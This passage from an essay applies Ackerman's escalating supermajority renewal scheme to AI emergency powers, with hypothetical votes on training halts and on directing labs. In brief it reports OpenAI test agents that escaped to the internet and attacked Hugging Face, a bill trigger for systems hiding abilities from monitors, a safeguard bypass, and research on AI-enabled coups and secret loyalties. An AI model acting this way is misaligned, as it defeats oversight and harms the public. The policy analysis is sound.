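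Ackerman thought habeas corpus was different from taxation, because the constitution expects Congress to levy taxes all the time but to suspend habeas corpus only in exceptional conditions. By setting a rising threshold, Congress would be interpreting in good faith its own duty to keep suspensions rare. He added that terrorist attacks are borderline cases of "rebellion" or "invasion", and that the threshold would stop Congress from stretching those words to cover ever more doubtful cases.

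This argument explains why Congress might want the rule better than it explains why a later Congress must obey it. Later members can also interpret their duties in good faith. If 75 senators believe that an invasion is still under way, it is hard to see why the view of senators who voted years before the attack should prevail. The constitution requires exceptional conditions for a suspension, but not a supermajority.

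Tribe and Gudridge doubted that the scheme would qualify as a lawful suspension. They wrote that the law on rebellion and invasion is so undeveloped that nobody can be sure it covers anything short of war, and Ackerman insists that terrorism is not war. If they are right, no majority, however large, could make the detentions lawful. Ackerman's best reply is the 1871 law, which treated the Klan as a rebellion if it could defy the state authorities by violence, even if it was not trying to overthrow them. He would leave the final decision to the Supreme Court.

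### What if most members vote to renew, but too few?

In a footnote, Tribe and Gudridge accepted that the thresholds would pose little constitutional problem for future Congresses if a simple majority could repeal them, as Ackerman assumes. But they asked whether the president could claim that an emergency continued if a majority voted to extend it but fell short of the required share, on the grounds that a simple majority was all Congress could constitutionally require.

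Suppose the law requires 80 per cent, and 75 senators and 330 representatives vote for an extension. After *Chadha*, the extension would probably have to be a joint resolution that goes to the president. If it reaches him and he signs it, it has met every constitutional requirement for becoming law. When two laws conflict, courts normally apply the later one, so the extension would probably override the threshold.

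The threshold would therefore work only if the presiding officers declared the resolution defeated and never sent it to the president. Ackerman expected judges to stop a defiant president just by counting votes, but if the president had signed the resolution, judges would first have to decide which majority the constitution requires.

Careful drafting could help a little. Both House bills provide that no later law overrides the new emergency rules unless it refers to them and expressly overrides them. With a clause like that, a court might refuse to treat the signed extension as overriding the 80 per cent requirement. But the same 75 senators could add the necessary sentence to their resolution.

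The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further, arguing that Congress may also require a supermajority to repeal a supermajority rule, so a statute could protect its own 80 per cent step. They consider this no more objectionable than other ways legislatures shape their successors' choices, such as creating agencies. Ackerman admits that their view would neatly solve his problem, but he does not find it at all plausible.

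He cites critics including John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who generally favour supermajority rules. Under their theory of "symmetric entrenchment", a law deserves protection from repeal by a simple majority only if it needed a supermajority to pass. An escalator that passed with 51 votes in the Senate could not require 80 for its repeal. This seems the better view, because a Congress with the power Posner and Vermeule describe could protect any law, not only a safeguard against permanent emergencies. A party about to lose an election could use that power to protect its tax cuts.

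### Powers that do not involve detention

Ackerman's argument depends on habeas corpus, but most American emergency powers have nothing to do with it. Presidents use them to move money between budgets, freeze foreign assets or control transport. These powers mostly come from Congress's ordinary authority over spending and trade, which the constitution gives it for constant use. A 60 per cent requirement for renewing them would look much like the tax rule that Ackerman opposed.

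His argument extends most plausibly to deploying soldiers inside the country. The Constitution lets Congress call out the militia to suppress insurrections and repel invasions, exceptional conditions much like those for suspending habeas corpus. Congress might therefore reason that long domestic deployments need unusually broad consent. But the same clause lets Congress call out the militia to enforce federal law, which is a much more ordinary purpose.

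Sanctions are a weaker case. The 1977 law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but Congress wrote that condition itself and can remove it by a simple majority. It is hard to argue that such a condition gives one Congress the right to bind another.

Congress could instead limit the power it delegates, for example by letting the president block foreign transactions for 60 days and requiring a new law to continue. Later majorities would be as free as before, but the opposition would not find it easier to block each successive renewal.

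### Amendment, statute or a rule of each house

The table compares three ways of adopting an escalator in the United States.

| Route | What it takes to adopt | What it takes to remove | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states | Another amendment | Very high |
| Statute | A majority of both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The same | Low in law, perhaps higher in politics |
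| Rule of each house | A vote of that house | A vote of that house | Lowest |

A constitutional amendment would settle the legal question, but Ackerman called one a "nonstarter" for his proposal because 13 states can block it. Amendment is easier in countries with more flexible constitutions, but it offers little protection against a party with enough seats to amend the constitution alone, as in Hungary.

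A statute is less balanced than the table suggests, because a president who wants to keep his emergency powers will veto a law that limits them. Congress may therefore need two-thirds of both houses to adopt an escalator, but only a simple majority to repeal it, since the president will sign the repeal. The flat three-fifths requirement proposed in Minnesota would also be an ordinary law that a later legislature could repeal.

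Ackerman relied partly on political consequences to deter repeal, but he also thought that repeal might have a legal effect. He argued that if Congress repealed the framework during a panic and went on detaining people, the Supreme Court should take this as an urgent signal to intervene. That would give the statute some force even after its repeal, but only in detention cases and only if the judges were willing to act.

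A rule of each house is the easiest to adopt, because it does not need the president's signature, but also the easiest to remove. The ARTICLE ONE Act treats its own voting procedures as rules of the two houses and recognises the right of either house to change them at any time. Either house could also change an escalating supermajority requirement in the same part of the bill.

The US Senate's written rules required 60 votes to end debate on most nominations, but in November 2013 the majority voted 52 to 48 to reinterpret them so that a simple majority was enough. A majority that wanted to prolong an emergency could reinterpret an 80 per cent requirement in the same way.

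The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. If Congress gave emergencies an expiry date and changed nothing else, 41 senators could block the first vote to approve an emergency, even in the week of an attack. The ARTICLE ONE Act avoids this by limiting debate. An escalating supermajority rule would need a similar provision for its first vote, because Ackerman's schedule requires only a simple majority at the start.

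## Would the rule suit emergency powers over AI?

An escalating supermajority requirement would suit emergency powers to use AI better than emergency powers to restrict it. A government that can direct AI laboratories or widen its surveillance will be tempted to keep those powers after the danger has passed, and the rule would force it to win over its opponents to do so. A halt on AI development, however, might have to last for years, and the rule would let a small minority end it even if the danger had not diminished.

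No law, bill or paper on AI appears to propose a threshold that rises at each renewal, so the analysis below is new. It uses hypothetical votes to apply Ackerman's schedule to emergency powers over AI, which he did not discuss.

### Powers to restrict AI and powers to use it

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from the two most capable, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the government neither published the order nor stated its legal basis. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It trained a filter to block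 the method, and full access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Four months earlier, the government had wanted to use AI rather than restrict it. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain the technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped that threat and had chosen instead to label the company a supply-chain risk and ban its products across the government.

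American presidents have other powers they could apply to AI, including the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 sanctions law, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Renewing a national emergency takes only a yearly notice, and in January 2026 the president extended one over energy without further explanation, according to Lawfare. An executive order of June 2026 dealt with advanced AI directly, but Perez points out that it does not specify who may order a company to stop running a model.

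Two bills before the US Congress would restrict AI. One, the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a system after a serious incident. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days. The order would have no end date, and Congress would not vote on it. The bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The measures it lists cover running a system but not training a new one.

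The other bill, Senator Bernie Sanders's AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would ban building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety reviews, jobs, the environment and local consent, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The ban would have the opposite effect to an escalator, because a minority able to block legislation could keep it in force.

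Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none of the seven fully explained when the system could restart. The law on stopping AI therefore lacks more than renewal votes, since most of it does not deal with how a stop should end.

The line between restricting AI and using it is also easy to blur. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June order after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and that he kept the right to reimpose it. According to Bove (2026), he wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Those commitments may have been sensible, but a government that can switch off a company's main product can also get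 the company to do things no law requires. A statute that separates the two kinds of power should therefore treat the conditions for lifting a restriction as a form of direction.

### Is an AI emergency like a terrorist attack?

Ackerman's trigger was an actual attack, not a secret report of a threat. The Kill Switch Act partly follows this approach. One of its triggers is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Its other triggers, such as a system hiding its abilities from the people monitoring it, are harder to see from outside.

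The bill also excludes anything that happens during testing. In July 2026, during an internal test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

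Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Even a real attack may not look like an AI emergency in its first week, and Ackerman would give the executive only a week before requiring a vote.

A government that waits for visible harm may also be too late to halt the training of a dangerous model. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Anyone who obtains the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can copy them like any other file. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, because containing them afterwards would be very hard. A government would then have to order a halt on the basis of a forecast,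 which Ackerman rejected as a trigger for emergency powers.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), however, suggests that governments may not become worried enough to consider a halt until an emergency has happened. A possible compromise is to let a halt begin when independent testers find that a model can do something on a list fixed in advance, such as carrying out a large cyberattack unaided. This would prevent officials from choosing the standard after seeing the result, though they could still argue about the test.

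Ackerman also assumed the danger would fade. He designed his scheme for attacks that cause short-term panic, not for threats to the survival of the state. Some AI dangers do fade. The one behind the June order may never have been serious, and it lasted less than three weeks. But if researchers learn how to build a system that can design weapons or automate AI research, that knowledge will remain. Barnett classes the development or release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

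A long halt would also change the direction of a whole industry, whereas Ackerman wanted to return a country to normal. *Emergency Powers for Good* (Chachko and Linos, 2024) argues that emergency measures with lasting effects can be legitimate if they follow a severe crisis, are transparent and limited in time, have broad political support and do not discriminate. An escalator would define "broad support" numerically. But Chachko and Linos look for consensus when a government adopts a measure, and a legislature that agrees on a halt in the first month may no longer agree in the tenth.

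Legislators would find it harder to learn the facts in an AI emergency than after a bombing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models. It also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Ackerman's opposition-led committees would have a right to the agency's documents, but few members could evaluate them, and the outside experts best able to help often work for the companies involved.

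Ackerman's remaining assumption, that the harm grows with time, holds for both kinds of power. AI surveillance adds every month to what the state knows about people who have done nothing wrong, and a halt leaves more chips idle and delays more medical research the longer it lasts. But Ackerman had in mind harm to detainees, who have little political influence, whereas a halt most directly harms some of the richest companies in the world.

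### A 90-day halt on large training runs

Suppose independent testers find that the next generation of models could disable a national power grid. A legislature of 100 members votes by 82 to 18 to stop all training runs above a certain size for 90 days. Each renewal lasts 60 days. The first needs 60 votes, the second 70 and the third 80. The danger does not change, but six members lose patience over the following seven months.

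| Day | Votes needed | Refusals that end the halt | Votes in favour | Computing power needed to train the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 50 | 82 | 100 |
| 90 | 60 | 41 | 80 | 36 to 76 |
| 150 | 70 | 31 | 78 | 19 to 64 |
| 210 | 80 | 21 | 76 (fails) | 9 to 53 |

The halt ends on day 210, although 76 members want to continue it and nobody has found a way to make the models safe. Eighteen members were against it from the beginning, so its opponents needed only three more votes to end it.

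The halt would also become more intrusive, and so harder to defend, as the number of votes needed to renew it rose. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If that research continues, by day 210 a company could train the dangerous model with between 9 and 53 per cent of the original computing power, as the last column shows. The legislature would have to lower the limit at each renewal, which would affect smaller companies and universities, or restrict the research itself. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

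Lobbying makes the problem worse. A company that wants to defeat the first vote needs 50 members to refuse. By day 210 it needs only 21, and it can concentrate on those whose constituencies depend on data centres or chip factories. Ackerman meant the veto to help people who could not otherwise defend themselves, but here it would help companies that already employ lobbyists.

The companies might not all be on the same side, however. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the most advanced AI development. In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. A company with the best model might welcome a halt that stopped its rivals from catching up. Legislators would then hear from well-funded lobbyists on both sides,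 whose arguments would not be good evidence about the danger.

The greatest difficulty is a danger that persists. Suppose that it lasts two years and that, while the danger is real, a renewal wrongly fails 2 per cent of the time at the 60 per cent threshold, 5 per cent at 70 and 12 per cent at 80. The halt would face 11 renewal votes, nine at 80 per cent. If the votes were independent, it would have a 29 per cent chance of surviving them all, compared with 80 per cent under a flat 60 per cent requirement. In practice, members who have voted for a halt once will tend to do so again, which would raise both figures, but a 12 per cent risk that looks tolerable in one vote would still become very large over nine.

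Under Ackerman's de-escalation rule, the 76 supporters could not restore the halt until day 270, when the threshold would fall to 70 votes. If the first renewal then needed 80, the halt would lapse again on day 330. Companies save their progress regularly during training, so they could train for two months, stop for two and resume where they had left off.

Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint on AI requires rival states to verify each other's compliance. A government considering a halt at its own laboratories would also want to know how long its rival's halt will last. If 21 members of the rival's legislature have a chance to end it every 60 days, it is safest to assume that it will last only a few months.

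### A power to direct laboratories

Suppose the government responds to the same crisis by asking instead for the power to order AI laboratories to put its work first, adapt their models for the police and the intelligence services, and drop any conditions they place on the models' use. The governing party has 62 dependable votes, and the schedule is the same.

The party wins the first vote and the day-90 renewal on its own. On day 150 it needs 70 votes, so at least eight of the other 38 members must agree. In return for 60 more days, they could demand the limits that Anthropic wanted in February 2026, a ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government refuses, the power ends. If renewal took only a simple majority, the same party could keep the laboratories under its direction until the next election without conceding anything.

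A mistaken refusal to renew this power would also do less harm than a mistaken refusal to renew the halt. If the power lapses while the danger is real, the government can still buy AI services and companies can still choose to help, whereas if a halt lapses, every laboratory can resume training at once.

Lobbying is again unpredictable. A company that objects to the government's demands would try to persuade the opposition to refuse renewal, and its interests would match those of people who fear surveillance. A company that earns a great deal from the government's orders would want them to continue. The law could reduce that incentive by limiting payment to companies' costs.

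The schedule's weakness is its slow start. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power with far fewer helpers than in the past. They identify three dangers: AI systems loyal to a leader instead of to the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest systems. An emergency power to direct AI laboratories could lawfully give a government systems loyal to its leader and exclusive access to the strongest ones.

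Their argument also undermines Ackerman's hope that officials would obey the courts if a president ignored a lost vote, which depends on the state needing those officials. If AI systems can monitor suspects, plan operations and run much of the administration, a president needs less cooperation from officials who might refuse. No government has yet seized power in this way, so the research can only describe a risk. But 150 days is a long time to leave one party with such a power, and the person most likely to misuse it may not intend to hold the next vote.

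### Requests that no renewal vote covers

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. It had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

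On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. They had told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They also quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

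The next day, VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA objected to the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI. Exactly what the agency asked for, and how firmly, is therefore in dispute.

An escalator does not apply to such a request, because the government has used no legal power that could expire or be renewed by a vote. A company may still find it hard to refuse. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, under protest, although the arrangement was voluntary. Both companies had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to Anthropic.

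A formal pause might have fitted Ackerman's timetable unusually well. If the president had declared an emergency on 1 December and Congress had approved it on 8 December, the votes requiring 60, 70 and 80 per cent majorities would have fallen on 8 February, 8 April and 8 June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses. Much of the internet will probably take longer, but the danger should shrink as the work proceeds, and members of Congress could measure the progress before each vote.

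There was also a good reason to avoid a public debate, since a vote on whether to pause research into particular codes would have shown foreign intelligence services where to look. Committees could have briefed members in secret, but the vote itself would have been public. A legislature could keep the subject secret by describing the power in general terms, as "research on a listed subject", and letting only the committees see the list.

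Companies should be able to report a dangerous discovery and take advice on it, and requiring a vote whenever an official calls a laboratory would discourage them. A better rule would require agencies to tell the oversight committees within a few days of asking a company to stop or change its research. After 30 days, the request would lapse unless the government turned it into a formal order, which would then need renewal. The law would also have to forbid officials from punishing a company for refusing, for example by cancelling its contracts. This ban would be hard to enforce, because an agency can usually find another reason to cancel a contract.

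### How could the rule be adapted?

The simplest change is to give separate powers separate clocks. The intervals and majorities in this table are only illustrations.

| Power | First approval | Renewals | Majorities for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting large training runs | Simple majority, for 90 days | Every 90 days, for a year at most | 60 per cent each time |
| Directing laboratories | Simple majority, for 30 days | Every 30 days | 60, 70, then 80 per cent |
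| Expanding surveillance with AI | Simple majority, for 30 days | Every 30 days | 60, 70, then 80 per cent |

With these clocks, the 76 members in the first example could keep the halt for the full year. The party with 62 votes in the second example would need the opposition's help on day 60 instead of day 150. Separate votes would also stop a government from using a popular halt to win support for unpopular surveillance.

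Ordering a company to switch off one system may not need a vote in the legislature. Legislators are badly placed to judge a single company's product, and the company's rivals would lobby them. A court could review the order within days, and the order could expire after 30 days unless the government showed that the fault remained. The June order similarly ended after a technical fix, but the government alone decided when the fix was good enough.

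There needs to be a way to move from a halt to ordinary legislation, because a danger that lasts for years is no longer an emergency in any useful sense. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contrasts emergency restrictions with a licensing system, in which companies would have to show that a large model is safe before they train it, release its weights or sell access to it. The system is based on the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. An emergency law could require the government to introduce a licensing bill within 60 days of a halt and guarantee a final vote on it by the end of the year.

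Passing a permanent law would be the right result here, although it can also be a way to avoid a rising threshold. A licensing law would go through the normal stages, the courts could review it as usual, and a later majority could repeal it. The main risk is that Congress would take more than a year to pass one, and the halt would end with nothing to replace it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of advanced AI, was still before Congress in late November 2026, partly because its supporters disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws.

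Neither clock will work well if members cannot judge the evidence. Ackerman's committees would need the results of technical evaluations, not only the government's summary, and the opposition should be able to appoint its own testers with security clearance and access to the models. Under the Kill Switch Act, Congress would get a report on the incident, the order and the company, but the bill requires no later report on whether the danger had passed, which is what members would most need to know before a renewal. Amodei's proposal in September included evaluators who would work inside the companies. If their reports went to the opposition as well as the government, both sides would at least start from the same facts.

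Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failing to find a danger does not prove that there is none. Before a vote that requires 80 per cent, the government would stress the dangers testers had found, and its opponents would stress the tests that had found none. The law should state in advance which side has to prove its case. It would be reasonable to ask those who want to end a halt for evidence that the models are now safe enough. To renew powers of surveillance or powers to direct laboratories, the government should have to show that it still needs them.

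None of these changes can undo an irreversible act by the government or a company. If a halt lapses for two months and a laboratory releases the weights of a dangerous model, a later vote of 100 to 0 will not bring them back. If the government copies a laboratory's model on day 10 of an emergency, it may still have the copy after losing the vote on day 60, and Barnett doubts anyone could prove that every copy was gone.

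For acts of this kind, the law has to require a large majority before the act rather than at renewal. It could require 70 or 80 per cent of members to agree before the government takes possession of a model's weights or connects AI surveillance to private messages. In a 100-member legislature, 31 or 21 members could then block the act in the week of an attack, which is the usual danger of a high flat threshold. The danger is smaller if the government has a reversible alternative. For instance, it could use the model on the company's own computers, and the company could cut off the government's access on the day the power expired.
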